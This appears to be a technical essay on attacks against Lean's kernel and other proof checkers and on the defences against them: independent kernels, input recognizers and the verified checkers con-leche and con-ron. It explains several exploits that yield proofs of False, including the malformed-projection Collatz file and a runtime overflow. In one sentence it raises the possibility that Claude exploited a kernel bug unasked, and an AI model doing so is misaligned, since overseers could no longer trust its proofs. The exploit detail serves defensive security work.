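Size is more worrying. Mathlib has about 2.5 million lines of source code, so its export takes up roughly 2.4 kilobytes per line. At that rate, the 50-million-line project that de Moura mentions would produce about 120 gigabytes. A billion-line library would produce 2.4 terabytes, which would take seven hours to check with the fastest checker or more than nine days with the official kernel. These estimates are crude because other projects may have simpler proofs, but they support his call for binary formats and incremental checking.

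Lean already has a binary format that loads quickly, the .olean file. It is dangerous because it contains pointers and stored hash codes that let Lean skip building objects, and a text format could have the same fault. A binary export format for Lean could be as plain as the numbered proof graphs of Appel and colleagues.

A binary format would need to keep the features that make the text format safe. References should be numbers of earlier entries, so that one comparison rules out both missing entries and circular references. The checker should calculate hash codes itself, and should derive recursors or at least compare them with its own. Each name needs a length, which the checker should test against the rest of the file before reading the name, to avoid the mistake behind Heartbleed. The file should also begin with a fixed marker and a version number, so that a checker can tell how to read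 it. A tool like EverParse could handle all of this.

The savings would be useful but limited. If each of Mathlib's 112 million entries took one byte for its kind and four bytes for each of three numbers, the file would shrink to about 1.5 GB, not counting text and longer entries. Cutting 2.4 terabytes to a quarter would still leave 600 GB. For the largest libraries, avoiding rechecks of unchanged material will matter more.

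Incremental checking needs a record of what the checker has already accepted, and that record becomes another input that somebody might forge. Carneiro said in Rute's thread that a checker may skip a file's imports if a separate run has checked them. The checker must then confirm that the declarations are exactly the same. The short hash codes that the kernel uses for speed are unsuitable for this, since exploits have already relied on collisions between them. A cryptographic hash of each declaration and everything it depends on would be much safer. The record should also include the version of the kernel that did the checking, because otherwise a false theorem accepted before a soundness fix would stay accepted after it. The record can't go in the project's build directory, because Comparator's sandbox lets a submission write there, so a submission could mark its own theorems as already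 checked.

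## When two readers of one proof disagree

LangSec's third rule is that every reader must give an input the same meaning. Proof checking seems to rely on readers being able to disagree. Lean's developers want people to recheck proofs with kernels that different programmers wrote in different languages, hoping that a file that gets past one will fail in another. Such a disagreement is supposed to warn people that something is wrong, whereas between a certificate authority and a browser it would be a vulnerability.

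Which of these it is depends on what people do when the two readers disagree.

### Combining the verdicts

| Who has to accept a proof | What an attacker needs | What a harmless difference costs |
|---|---|---|
| Every checker | One file that gets past all of them | Some correct proofs |
| Any one checker | A file that gets past the weakest | Nothing |
| Each party's own checker | A file that gets past one party's checker | The parties believe different things |

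The certificate attacks of 2009 belong in the last row. The authority relied on its own reading, the browser relied on a different one, and nobody compared the two. Something similar could happen if a competition's organizer checked entries with one kernel and its sponsor used another.

The middle row describes a case inside Lean. With `native_decide`, a proof may use results from both Lean's ordinary evaluator and its compiled code, and a single difference between them made the string-slicing "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem possible. According to Trail of Bits, which found the fault while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6, it affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, but took five days to make the two evaluators agree. LangSec's rule applies fully here, because any difference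 between two readers that both contribute facts to one logic is a soundness bug.

Requiring every checker to accept is much safer, but it excludes some valid proofs. In the Lean Kernel Arena's results, a user who required both lean4lean and nanoda, Chris Bailey's checker in Rust, would lose nine of the 150 valid files: the seven that lean4lean wrongly rejects and the two with irregular numbering that nanoda declines. Most of the nine are artificial, but a mathematician might worry about the large file `navier-stokes-euler`, which lean4lean rejects and nanoda accepts after about eight minutes.

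Harmless differences also make disagreement between checkers less useful as an alarm. On the 30 files with no agreed answer, nanoda and lean4lean give opposite verdicts twice, and nanoda runs out of time on two more that lean4lean rejects. If such a difference turned up in a real proof, nobody could say which checker was at fault, because nobody has decided what the right answer is. A precise definition of the language would help even people who want their checkers to disagree, since every disagreement would then mean that at least one checker has a bug.

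Comparing verdicts is not enough either, because two checkers could accept the same file as proof of different theorems. A parser that merged two of Mathlib's names might have caused this. Adams points out in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that Coqchk, the separate checker supplied with Rocq, could list the names of the theorems it had checked but not display their statements. A user who runs a second checker needs to see the theorem statements as that checker parsed them.

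### How the Collatz file passed nanoda

Kumar's file got past two kernels, and it needed a different bug in each.

The file's malformed projection names the structure `C` but takes its field from a value of the unrelated structure `W`. Nanoda did not check the structure name in a projection, so it could accept this one.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-prop"* shows with a related fault how little it takes to get from a badly checked projection to False. The file defines a structure `Wrapper` whose only field, `p`, is a proof of False. Nobody should be able to build a `Wrapper`, but the file builds one from a proof of True and then extracts `p`:

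```
badFalse : False := (Wrapper.mk True.intro).p
```

A checker that infers the projection's type without checking how its argument was built will find a `Wrapper`, look up the declared type of `p`, and accept the result as a proof of False.

The official kernel checked the names in projections, but bug #14576 left one place unchecked, the unused label in a nested inductive type. Nanoda checked that place. To exploit nanoda, the file put a term there that nanoda wrongly accepted and that the official kernel would have rejected anywhere else.

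According to Lean's release notes, the nature of the bug made such a combination possible. If a kernel never checks a term, the attacker can fill that term with something another kernel wrongly accepts. The equality bug gave the attacker much less freedom, because the attack needed a particular construction with colliding hash codes, which a second kernel would also have had to accept.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug independently, and de Moura writes that the fix came a week before Gopinathan reported the Lean bug. Going by these dates, an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected Kumar's file on the day he published it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested another explanation, that models strong enough to find bugs like Lean's had recently become available.

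Breitner's explanation, if correct, weakens the usual argument for running several checkers. When faults occur by chance, two programs rarely fail on the same input, and each extra checker greatly reduces the chance that all of them fail together. But an attacker who can search both programs for bugs needs only one in each and a way to trigger both with one file. That is still harder than finding a single bug, but each extra checker adds to the attacker's work rather than multiplying it.

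De Moura concludes that independent checking still works as long as users keep both kernels up to date. The public Comparator website now runs nanoda by default, and Lean's developers track changes to nanoda daily.

### How independent are the checkers?

Two days after the fix, Paulson wrote that he was "not aware of a single instance" in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and then finding that the spare doesn't start either.

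Two days later, de Moura published what looks like a rebuttal. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity. The AI found more programming mistakes, which took six pull requests to fix, and nanoda caught every one of those mistakes.

Both can be right. Paulson asked whether a second checker had ever caught a mistake. In de Moura's cases the AI had already found the mistake, and running nanoda showed that it would have caught an exploit if somebody had submitted one. In an earlier case, *Lean4Lean* reports a soundness bug found through an attempt to verify a kernel, not through a disagreement between two checkers. Second checkers may also have caught few mistakes in practice because hardly anybody submitted hostile proofs before 2026.

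De Moura's evidence suggests that nanoda shares few of the official kernel's mistakes, but it comes from a search of one kernel. It doesn't show how hard it would be to find a matching pair, and the one public exploit known to have passed both kernels contained such a pair.

The later exploits built on the equality bug give a little more support. One of them extracts `true` and `false` from a supposed proposition, and the official kernel accepted it in versions up to 4.33.0. Other kernels rejected the file, but for different reasons. Some rejected the type at the start of the attack because they could not reduce it to a proposition or a data type. Others, according to Lean's description of the test, accepted the type but rejected the later step that extracts data from it. An attacker would have had to get past both defences.

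Current scores in the Arena are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests are public and programmers can repair their checkers until they pass. Lean4lean rejects the Collatz test today, but in July it had the same bug as the official kernel. Carneiro had ported its treatment of inductive types from the official code, which lacked the necessary check, so using a different programming language did not help. The checker's description in Lean Kernel Arena calls it "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro's correctness proof didn't yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks somebody trying to finish that part would have found the bug.

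Counting checkers therefore overstates how many independent checks a user gets. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental fork of nanoda that skips some comparisons between the types of proofs. Several other entries have names that suggest the same ancestry, though kiota is explicitly described as not being a nanoda fork. A fork is useful for testing a new idea, but it inherits any mistakes in the code its author didn't change.

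Adams made the same point about older systems. A second checker helps less if the same team wrote it or if it shares critical code with the first. The Rocq team also wrote Coqchk, which used more than 3,000 lines of Rocq's code, around two-fifths of the total, alongside 4,500 lines of its own.

His own partial audit of the Kepler proof is an example of better practice. Adams recorded the inference steps in the proof's main text, leaving out the large computer calculations, and replayed them in both HOL Light and HOL Zero, a checker he had designed for such work. HOL Light took about half an hour and HOL Zero about six hours. He used two systems so that an unknown flaw in one would be less likely to matter, though both are written in OCaml. He did not count this as an independent audit because he had worked on the Kepler project.

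### Two versions of DRAT

The SAT solvers' format DRAT provides a case where a written definition existed and the checkers followed a different one.

A DRAT proof can delete clauses as well as add them, which saves the checker work. Under the written definition, a deleted clause is gone. The common checkers ignore the instruction if the clause is a unit, meaning that it currently forces the value of some variable. To see the difference, take the earlier example with four clauses about *x* and *y*, add "not w" as an alternative in each, and put *w* itself in front:

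```
1.  w
2.  not w or x or y
3.  not w or x or not y
4.  not w or not x or y
5.  not w or not x or not y
```

Clause 1 makes *w* true, so the other clauses reduce to the original four, which no values satisfy together. Suppose a proof deletes clause 1 and then derives *x* and a contradiction, as before. By the written definition this proof is wrong, because setting *w* to false satisfies every remaining clause. A common checker ignores the deletion, so it keeps *w* true and accepts the proof.

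The opposite can happen too. Suppose a formula contains a clause *v*, and this variable occurs nowhere else. A proof may delete *v* and then add "not *v*". The written definition allows this because nothing constrains the variable after the deletion, so the solver can choose its value freely. A checker that ignored the deletion still has *v*, so it rejects the new clause. Each version therefore accepts some proofs that the other rejects.

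This caused little trouble in practice because many solvers had a matching fault. They wrote deletions for unit clauses that they were still using, and the checkers ignored those deletions. Altmanninger (2020) writes in *Frying the Egg Roasting the Chicken* that "two wrongs in this case do make a right." A checker built from the written definition alone would have rejected proofs from good solvers.

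Rebola-Pardo and Biere, in *Two Flavors of DRAT* (2018), worked out the rules that the common checkers actually follow and treated them as a proof system of their own. If a checker following these rules accepts a proof, the formula is unsatisfiable. These rules and the specified ones therefore disagree about which proofs count but never about the formula. Here it is safe to accept a proof when any one checker does, but only because both sets of rules have been shown to be sound. The difference still matters to people who write solvers, or tools that use the proofs for something other than checking, because they have to know which set of rules they are dealing with.

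### People are readers too

The last reader of a theorem is usually a person looking at a screen. The kernel stores the statement as a tree, which a printer turns into text. Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, calls a system Pollack-consistent if it can read back any formula it prints and get the same formula. If the printed text reads back as something else, the system has an internal parser differential.

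Adams gives an example from HOL Light, where `?x.` means "there is an x such that" and `!y.` means "for every y". HOL Light let a program give a variable any name at all, so he named one `!y. y`, including the space. He then proved that some number equals this variable, which is trivially true:

```
proved:    ?x. v = x         where v is the variable named "!y. y"
printed:   ?x. !y. y = x
```

The printed version states that there is a number that every number equals. The kernel worked correctly, and running ten more kernels would not help, because they would all check the tree rather than the printed version. The trick is the same as putting a space in a name in Lean's old export format, except that it misleads a person instead of a parser.

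HOL Light's printer also left out types, so a theorem proved only for a type with a single element could appear to hold for all values. *Stateless HOL* (2011) describes another case, in a version of the system that lets users undo definitions. If a user defines X, undoes the definition and defines X differently, the kernel keeps the two constants apart and does not allow theorems about one to be combined with theorems about the other. But the printer shows both constants as X, so the user sees theorems that appear to contradict each other. The paper suggests marking theorems about the old X as obsolete when they are printed.

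HOL Zero addresses most of these problems. It prints formulas unambiguously, adding types where a reader would need them, and lets users look up every axiom, definition and display setting. It also blocks an attack on names that worked in HOL Light. At the time, OCaml let programs change strings in place, so a few lines of code could give the constant for "true" the name of the constant for "false", apply an inference rule, and change the name back. This produced a theorem stating False and left no trace of the renaming. HOL Zero prevents this by making its own copies of strings.

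Adams offered $100 to anyone who found a flaw in HOL Zero's logic or its display. As of 2016, the most recent flaw dated from 2011. He acknowledged one remaining weakness: a user's program could replace trusted parts of the system, including the printer, with fakes.

A successful round trip doesn't prove that the printer is right. If a system printed "true" as "false" and "false" as "true", and its parser made the same swap, every formula would read back correctly. Adams therefore also asks for faithfulness, meaning that the text must represent the formula the kernel holds. Kubota attached a working version of the swap, for a system called R0, to a message to an Isabelle mailing list.

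Someone who reads the source of a proof still needs a reliable printer. Early in his paper, Adams shows what he presents as a typical extract from the Kepler proof. Several pages later, he reveals that he altered it to prove a false statement, using one of HOL Light's known weaknesses, and challenges readers to work out how.

Comparator avoids the printer, because the user writes the statement instead of reading it, and the tool compares terms. But users still have to know how Lean will interpret what they write. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025), which compares ways of testing machine translations of theorems into Lean, gives an example. The problem was to prove that a particular polynomial has no factors, and the translation referred to it by an undefined name, `wilsons_poly`. A person would assume the name meant the polynomial in the problem, but Lean treated it as an arbitrary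 variable, so the formal statement claimed that every polynomial with integer coefficients has no factors, which is false. The translation still passed a test that used Lean to check whether it matched the reference statement, presumably because Lean filled in the variable with the right polynomial. Printing the full statement, with its hidden variables, would have exposed the mistake.

### Faithful text, wrong theorem

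Adams lists misleading display and wrong formal statements as separate concerns, and they need separate remedies. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The text contains no trick, and Lean and a careful mathematician will read it the same way. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so the statement is false when *a*, *b* and *c* are 0 and *n* is 3. A program can test whether a statement survives being printed and read back, but no rule about parsers can catch this error, because the theorem the author had in mind is not part of the input.

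Anyone would notice this mistake as soon as they tried to prove the statement. A statement that is true but not the intended one is harder to notice. Of the roughly 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem at all, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

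Even a short statement can depend on many definitions. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. To know what it proves, a reader would have to check around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, in a library that AI wrote. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully, and thought the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

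## Which recorded bugs the rules would have stopped

Lean 4.33.0 came out on 10 August 2026, about two weeks after the Collatz file. Its release notes list twelve changes to the kernel, which are a small but useful test of the rules of language-theoretic security. Lean's developers noted which changes fixed soundness bugs and whether those bugs affected people who check proofs with Comparator.

Going by the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), six of the twelve concern actual or possible soundness bugs. AI helped find all six. One was the bug behind the Collatz file, and Patrick Hulin found another with GPT-5.6 Sol. Judging by the pull requests that de Moura lists, the other four came from OpenAI's search of the kernel.

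### Six soundness bugs

The numbers in the table refer to the repairs. The four rules, given earlier, are a simple input language, full recognition before use, the same meaning for every reader, and no tolerance of malformed input.

| Repair | What was wrong | Comparator users affected? | Rule that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| #14498 | The value of an opaque declaration could contain free variables | No | 2, with a scope check |
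| #14607 | Other gaps in the checks for free variables (possibly harmless) | No | 2, with the same check |
| #14616 | A user's names could clash with the kernel's own | No | 2, by reserving those names |
| #14609 | A fault in the module system | No | Unclear |
| #14613 | The kernel missed that some universe levels can mean Prop | Yes | 1, in part |
| #14577 | The kernel never checked the unused labels of nested types (the Collatz bug) | Yes | None, outside the kernel |

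When Lean's kernel checks the body of a function, it gives the function's variable a temporary name, called a free variable in Lean, and records the type it assumes for it. A finished declaration must not contain free variables, because by then the assumption no longer applies. The kernel checked for them in definitions and theorems, but not in the values of opaque declarations, which are constants that it never unfolds. A malicious metaprogram could use this gap to prove False.

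The code had the right check but omitted it from one branch, which is how shotgun parsing usually fails. A recognizer that checked the scope of every declaration, whatever its kind, would have caught #14498 and probably the gaps that #14607 closed. Comparator's users were safe because the export format cannot represent a free variable.

The name clash in #14616 resembles SQL injection. The kernel creates auxiliary types for nested types and gives them names containing `_nested`. A user could also choose such a name, and the kernel might then confuse the user's declaration with its own. Lean's kernel now rejects every declaration that uses one of these names, which is the fix a LangSec advocate would recommend. Comparator's users were not affected, but other checkers may be open to a similar problem through text input. In the Lean Kernel Arena's November results, three of the 36 checkers wrongly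 accepted an export file called `nested-name-capture`.

The module fault is hard to classify. Lean's module system can expose a definition's type to other files while hiding its body, so two files that import the same declaration can receive different information about it. The fault therefore plausibly broke the third rule, but the release notes describe it in only one line and don't explain the mechanism.

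The level fault is more interesting because it survives export. Lean sorts types into numbered levels, with propositions at level 0, called Prop. A level can also be an expression such as `imax a b`, which equals 0 if *b* is 0 and the larger of *a* and *b* otherwise. So `imax 1 0` equals 0, even though it isn't written as 0.

Suppose an attacker declares a type at level `imax 1 0` with two constructors, `yes` and `no`. That level equals 0, so the type is a proposition, and Lean treats its members as equal because they are proofs. But a kernel that fails to recognize the level as 0 treats the type as ordinary data and gives it a recursor that can tell `yes` from `no`. The attacker can then use this contradiction to prove False. The release notes describe the fix but not an exploit, which would presumably work roughly this way.

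A stricter format that required every level in its simplest form would have let a recognizer reject `imax 1 0` before it reached the kernel. The recognizer could not have rejected `imax 1 v`, though, where *v* is a variable that may later be set to 0. Lean needs such expressions because a statement about all members of some type is a proposition whatever the type's level. The kernel therefore has to handle both *v* = 0 and *v* > 0, even with the stricter format.

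A recognizer that doesn't check types could not have caught the Collatz bug, because the bad label was well formed, well scoped and correctly numbered. In LangSec's terms, the fault was that the kernel used a declaration, by translating it, before checking all of it. Applying the second rule inside the kernel would have prevented the bug. But applied there, the rule amounts to "check everything first", which the developers already believed they were doing.

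### A better score than it looks

A recognizer in front of the kernel would therefore have stopped three of the six bugs and partly covered the level fault, while the module fault remains undecided. The practical gain is smaller than that count suggests, because none of the three affected users of Comparator, which already turns every proof into text and rebuilds it. Following the rules that far gave users most of the benefit, and the two faults that still affected them are the ones the rules handle worst.

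The bugs that export stops also added little to what attackers could do, since a malicious metaprogram in the kernel's process already has more direct ways to cheat. A recognizer matters more for a tool meant to catch such metaprograms. Hanson's negative number got past two of these tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify.

Several of the six changes that did not repair known soundness bugs nevertheless apply the rules inside the kernel. One checks the types of local declarations "sooner". Another checks more of the kernel's invariants explicitly, and a third compares the structure names in projections, a field that nanoda had also neglected. The developers seem to have arrived at these changes through ordinary good practice, without citing LangSec.

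The release also contains a change outside that list that fits the third rule well. Lean's kernel stops checking a proof if the calculations nest too deeply. Until version 4.33.0, the limit depended on the size of the machine's stack, so it varied with the platform and with how Lean was compiled. Two people running the same kernel on the same file could get different results. The limit is now a setting that is the same everywhere, and users can raise it.

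Even if these six bugs were a random sample of soundness bugs, three out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 88%. They are not a random sample, because four of them came from one search of one kernel within days of a public embarrassment, and a model that reads source code may find a missing check more easily than a subtle error in the theory. The classification also relies on hindsight, as does the OpenSSL survey by Momot and colleagues, and on one-sentence descriptions of the bugs.

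The rules do no better against later bugs. The hunt continued, and de Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August. Version 4.33.0 still contained the kernel's unreliable record of equal terms, which led to proofs of False that survive export. Every line of those exported files is well formed. The attack on the reference counter needs a lot of memory, so a limit on submission size might have helped. Such a limit would follow LangSec's advice to narrow a format to what the code can handle, but one low enough to be safe could exclude some real libraries.

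### Rocq's seven proofs of False

A March 2026 experiment provides a second sample of bugs, this one from more than one proof assistant. Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, search for proofs of False in several kernels. It found seven in Rocq, two in nanoda and none in Lean's official kernel. Most of the Rocq proofs exploited bugs in the guard checker or the module system.

The guard checker decides whether a recursive function is sure to end. Rocq's users can define such functions directly, and without this check they could write:

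```
Fixpoint bad (n : nat) : False := bad n.
```

The types are correct, because if `bad` turns any number into a proof of False, then `bad n` is a proof of False, as the definition requires. Rocq rejects the function only because it calls itself on the same number and so never ends. That is easy to see here, but useful functions call themselves inside other functions, or on arguments that are smaller for some indirect reason. The guard checker has to accept as many of these as it safely can, and each extra case it accepts is another chance for a mistake.

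The definitions it examines have already passed the parser, so a mistake there is not an input-format fault. A typical mistake in the module system is not one either. The module system lets users leave parts of a development open and supply them later, and the kernel has to check whether a supplied part has the properties the development assumed, which depends on what the part means.

The first rule is more relevant. Lean's kernel has no guard checker, because Lean's elaborator rewrites recursive functions in terms of recursors and the kernel checks only the result. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel rejects the function. According to *Lean4Lean*, Lean's designers chose simpler primitives partly because of periodic reports of unsoundness in Rocq, whose kernel has many interacting features.

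The experiment supports small kernels, but not strongly. Bug #14576 was already in Lean's kernel in March, and Opus 4.6 did not find it. By July, people using newer models were finding one bug after another. The score of zero may therefore reflect the model's limits as much as Lean's quality. Paulson, who argues for much smaller kernels than Lean's, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

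### Faults beneath the kernel

A checker also depends on the compiler that built it and on the runtime, the library that manages its memory while it runs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a buffer overflow that Claude found in Lean's runtime in April 2026. Claude was testing lean-zip, a compression library with a machine-checked proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. The experimenter removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, which feed a program many mutated inputs, for about 19 hours.

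A crafted 156-byte ZIP file triggers the overflow by giving the length of its compressed data as 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in a machine word. To store an array of *n* bytes, Lean's runtime allocates *n* + 24 bytes, with the extra 24 for a header. Adding 24 to 2⁶⁴ − 1 wraps around to 23, so the runtime allocates about 23 bytes and then lets the operating system read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes into them.

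A file with a stated length of a few exabytes instead made the program run out of memory and stop. In both cases, lean-zip's archive parser had passed the length on without checking it against the file's size, a check that the ordinary `unzip` program makes. Nobody had verified that parser, and the fuzzers found no memory faults in the verified code.

LangSec's second rule would have blocked both files, but the faulty addition would have stayed in the runtime, where another program could still trigger it. Lean's text export has no length fields, so a text export file can't start this attack, though a binary export file might.

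The string-slicing fault from September also lies beneath the kernel, and Trail of Bits stresses that it is not a kernel soundness issue. But any checker written in Lean is a compiled Lean program. A proof about the checker covers the logical definitions of its functions, while the computer runs the compiled versions. If the checker called a function whose two versions disagreed, the program could run incorrectly even though the proof was correct.

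### What con-leche's proof guarantees

Breitner thinks it was always clear that the real fix for soundness bugs is a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Con-leche, which Claude wrote and verified under his close supervision, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean to have such a proof. In de Moura's statement of the theorem, every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

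A model assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every term. In the usual construction, a true proposition becomes a set with one member and a false one becomes the empty set. For example, `swap` is the theorem that *p* and *q* together imply *q* and *p*. If both propositions are true, each conjunction becomes a set with one member, and the proof becomes the function that maps the first set's member to the second's. If either is false, both conjunctions become empty, and there is exactly one function from the empty set to itself, so the theorem still holds. Terms that are definitionally equal, like 2 + 2 and 4, become the same object.

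In the model, False is the empty set. A proof of False would have to be a member of that set, so no environment with a model contains such a proof. This holds even for files nobody has thought of yet, whereas the Arena's tests cover only the 277 files in its collection. Working through the soundness proof would also have exposed the Collatz bug, because it requires showing that every part of an accepted declaration has a meaning in the model, and an unchecked label might not have one.

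The theorem also settles a worry about Lean's logic. Some people suspected that the rules for nested inductive types were inconsistent, so that even a perfect implementation would have proved False. Breitner always thought they exaggerated the danger and that the risk was in the bookkeeping. A model rules out both problems.

### What the proof assumes

The set that represents a level in Lean must contain everything one can build from its members, including all their subsets. Ordinary set theory cannot prove that such sets exist above the lowest levels. Carneiro's model, which con-leche follows, therefore assumes inaccessible cardinals. These are infinite sizes too large for any such construction to reach from below.

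By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Lean cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Con-leche's proof is a Lean proof, so it has to assume that the set theory is consistent.

This assumption is about as modest as it could be. Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had shown that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if ordinary set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) sharpens this by showing that Lean proves a statement of second-order arithmetic, which concerns natural numbers and sets of them, if and only if that set theory does. A number theorist who accepts the set theory therefore has no separate reason to worry about Lean's logic.

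Relying on con-leche's proof also seems circular, because the official kernel checked it, and that kernel's bugs made con-leche necessary. A soundness bug could in principle have let a faulty proof through, but only by accident or because Claude exploited the bug unasked, and the same proof would also have had to pass other kernels. The Arena includes a 669 MB test file named `con-leche`, presumably the exported development, and 27 of the 36 checkers accept it. Many of those 27 share code, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 27 independent checks would be, but they include nanoda and lean4lean.

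### What the proof leaves out

De Moura states the theorem for environments, which are what the checker holds after it has read a file, and doesn't mention the parser. If the parser misread the file, con-leche still could not accept a proof of False, because it would check whatever the parser had built. But it might check a different theorem from the one in the file, which is nearly as bad for a user who wants to know whether a particular conjecture is true.

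As de Moura words it, the theorem would also hold for a checker that accepts a bad proof of a true statement. The toy checker with circular proofs showed why this can matter. Someone who offers a bounty wants a derivation, but the existence of a model guarantees only that the accepted statements are true in it. There is no sign that con-leche, which uses ordinary type checking, accepts such proofs.

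Con-leche also handles a smaller part of Lean than the official kernel. In the November results it accepted none of the 97 invalid files but declined three of them, along with six of the 150 valid ones. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this limit affected the checking of the AI-written proof announced on 20 November, whose export is 61.6 GB of text. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the export because one inductive type had a constructor that takes a function returning that type. A newer con-leche supported this and accepted all 1,468,418 declarations.

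A refusal of this kind is safe if the program that calls the checker handles it correctly. Con-leche gives refusals and rejections different exit codes, so a script that counted only rejections as failures would treat a file that con-leche had declined to check as passing.

### What it costs

The verified checker con-leche is faster than the official kernel. De Moura reported in October that it needed 0.69 times as many instructions as the official kernel to check Mathlib, and took about 100 seconds on eight threads. By late November the Arena listed it at 17.0 minutes of processor time, against 33.7 for the official kernel, and half the memory. It is still slower than the fastest unverified checker, nano-lean, which took 63 seconds.

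Con-leche was the fastest of the checkers Sutherland ran on the full export for the Riemann hypothesis. It took 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, while nanoda took almost 28 minutes on 80. The official kernel uses only one thread and was still running when Sutherland last updated the page.

The main argument against verification used to be the labour it took. Breitner started on his first, unsuccessful attempt at a self-justifying checker on 30 July, and Lean was shipping con-leche by 15 October. A few years ago a project like this would have taken a specialist years, as lean4lean has. The recognizer that LangSec recommends still takes much less work to build, but it is no longer obvious that a team has to choose between a recognizer and verification.

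### Protecting the compiled program

Con-leche's proof does not cover Lean's compiler or runtime, including the library for large integers. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler and runtime, and used the tool Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron is also faster and checks Mathlib in 9.55 minutes.

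De Moura recommends running both checkers. Since the algorithm is proved sound, he reasons, any remaining bug is probably in Lean's compiler or runtime, and Rust's is very unlikely to have the same one. This is the old argument for independent checkers, and its weakness is that an attacker can use two different bugs, as the Collatz file showed. The argument is stronger here than for two ordinary kernels, because the attacker can no longer look for a missing check in either program's logic. They have to find a usable fault in each of two compilers or runtimes and reach both with one proof file. Both checkers still use the same theorem statement, so running both won't catch a mistake in it.

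The hardened memory allocator in `lake check --paranoid` works on the official kernel instead. It could help against faults like the overflowing reference counter, but not against bugs that make the runtime calculate a wrong answer without corrupting memory, as a bug in large-number arithmetic could.

Users of SAT solvers have had a more complete answer since 2021. Tan, Heule and Myreen wrote cake_lpr, a checker for LRAT proofs and a more general format, in CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has a machine-checked correctness proof. They proved that if the checker's machine code reports that it has verified a formula as unsatisfiable, the text in the input file parses to a formula that no values satisfy. The theorem relies on a model of the processor and of how the program reads files, but users don't have to trust the compiler.

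The theorem also covers the parser. This matters because the checker drat-trim read −010 as −8, and a proof that began with the parsed formula would not have ruled out that mistake. The theorem still relies on a definition of parsing, which a person has to read and agree describes the file format, so LangSec's requirement for an exact, simple definition of the input language still applies.

Con-leche cannot yet have this kind of guarantee because Lean has no verified compiler. De Moura says Lean's developers want to verify parts of the compiler.

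### The slower route of lean4lean

Carneiro's lean4lean includes a formal statement of Lean's typing rules, and Carneiro is proving that the checker follows them. The rules apply to a simplified language with six kinds of expression: variables, levels, constants, applications, functions and function types. A single relation covers both typing and equality, because "*e* has type *A*" is defined to mean that *e* equals itself at type *A*.

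When Carneiro wrote the *Lean4Lean* paper, he had verified some representative functions of the checker. The largest gap was inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. In October de Moura expected the whole verification to be finished within a few months. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the theory but nobody had published it yet.

The Lean4lean result will be worth having even though con-leche exists. Lean4lean follows the official C++ kernel closely, so a proof about it also tests the official kernel's design, and the attempt has already exposed a soundness bug in that kernel. Its theorem will also be the one a bounty's sponsor needs, because it connects each accepted proof with Lean's rules and not only with a model. In return, users accept a checker that took 20% longer than the official kernel on Mathlib in November. Lean4lean also has a step limit. Five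 of the 175,187 modules in the Riemann proof hit it, but they passed when Sutherland raised it.

### Which remedy removes which bugs

The table treats the remedies separately, although a careful user would combine them. The last column means running con-ron as well as con-leche, or the official kernel with the hardened allocator.

| Fault | Recognizer on exported text | Proof that the checker is sound | Second runtime or hardened allocator |
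|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed objects, such as Hanson's negative number | Stops it | Does not apply | Unlikely to help |
| Free variables and reserved names | Stops it | Stops it | No |
| The Collatz bug, the level fault and the equality bug | No, except some levels | Stops it | No |
| Overflows and other runtime faults | Blocks some routes | No | Stops many |
| A parser that merges two names | Stops it | Only if the proof covers the parser | Only if the parsers differ |
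| A statement that is not the intended one | No | No | No |

The recognizer and the soundness proof clearly overlap in only one row of the table, and the bugs in that row never affected Comparator's users. Of the remedies in the table, only the proof fully handles the third row, which includes the exploits that survived export. A second kernel such as nanoda often catches those exploits too, but it isn't guaranteed to.

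A verified checker still needs the input rules. A proof about a Lean program covers only inputs that are genuine Lean values, and Hanson's negative "natural number" is not one. If a verified checker loaded it from an .olean file, the theorem would not apply, and the compiled code could do anything. This is a practical concern, because Sutherland ran lean4lean on the compiled files of the Riemann proof, module by module. That was reasonable because he had compiled the files himself and also checked them as text with other kernels. For a stranger's compiled files, even a finished correctness proof for lean4lean would not be enough.
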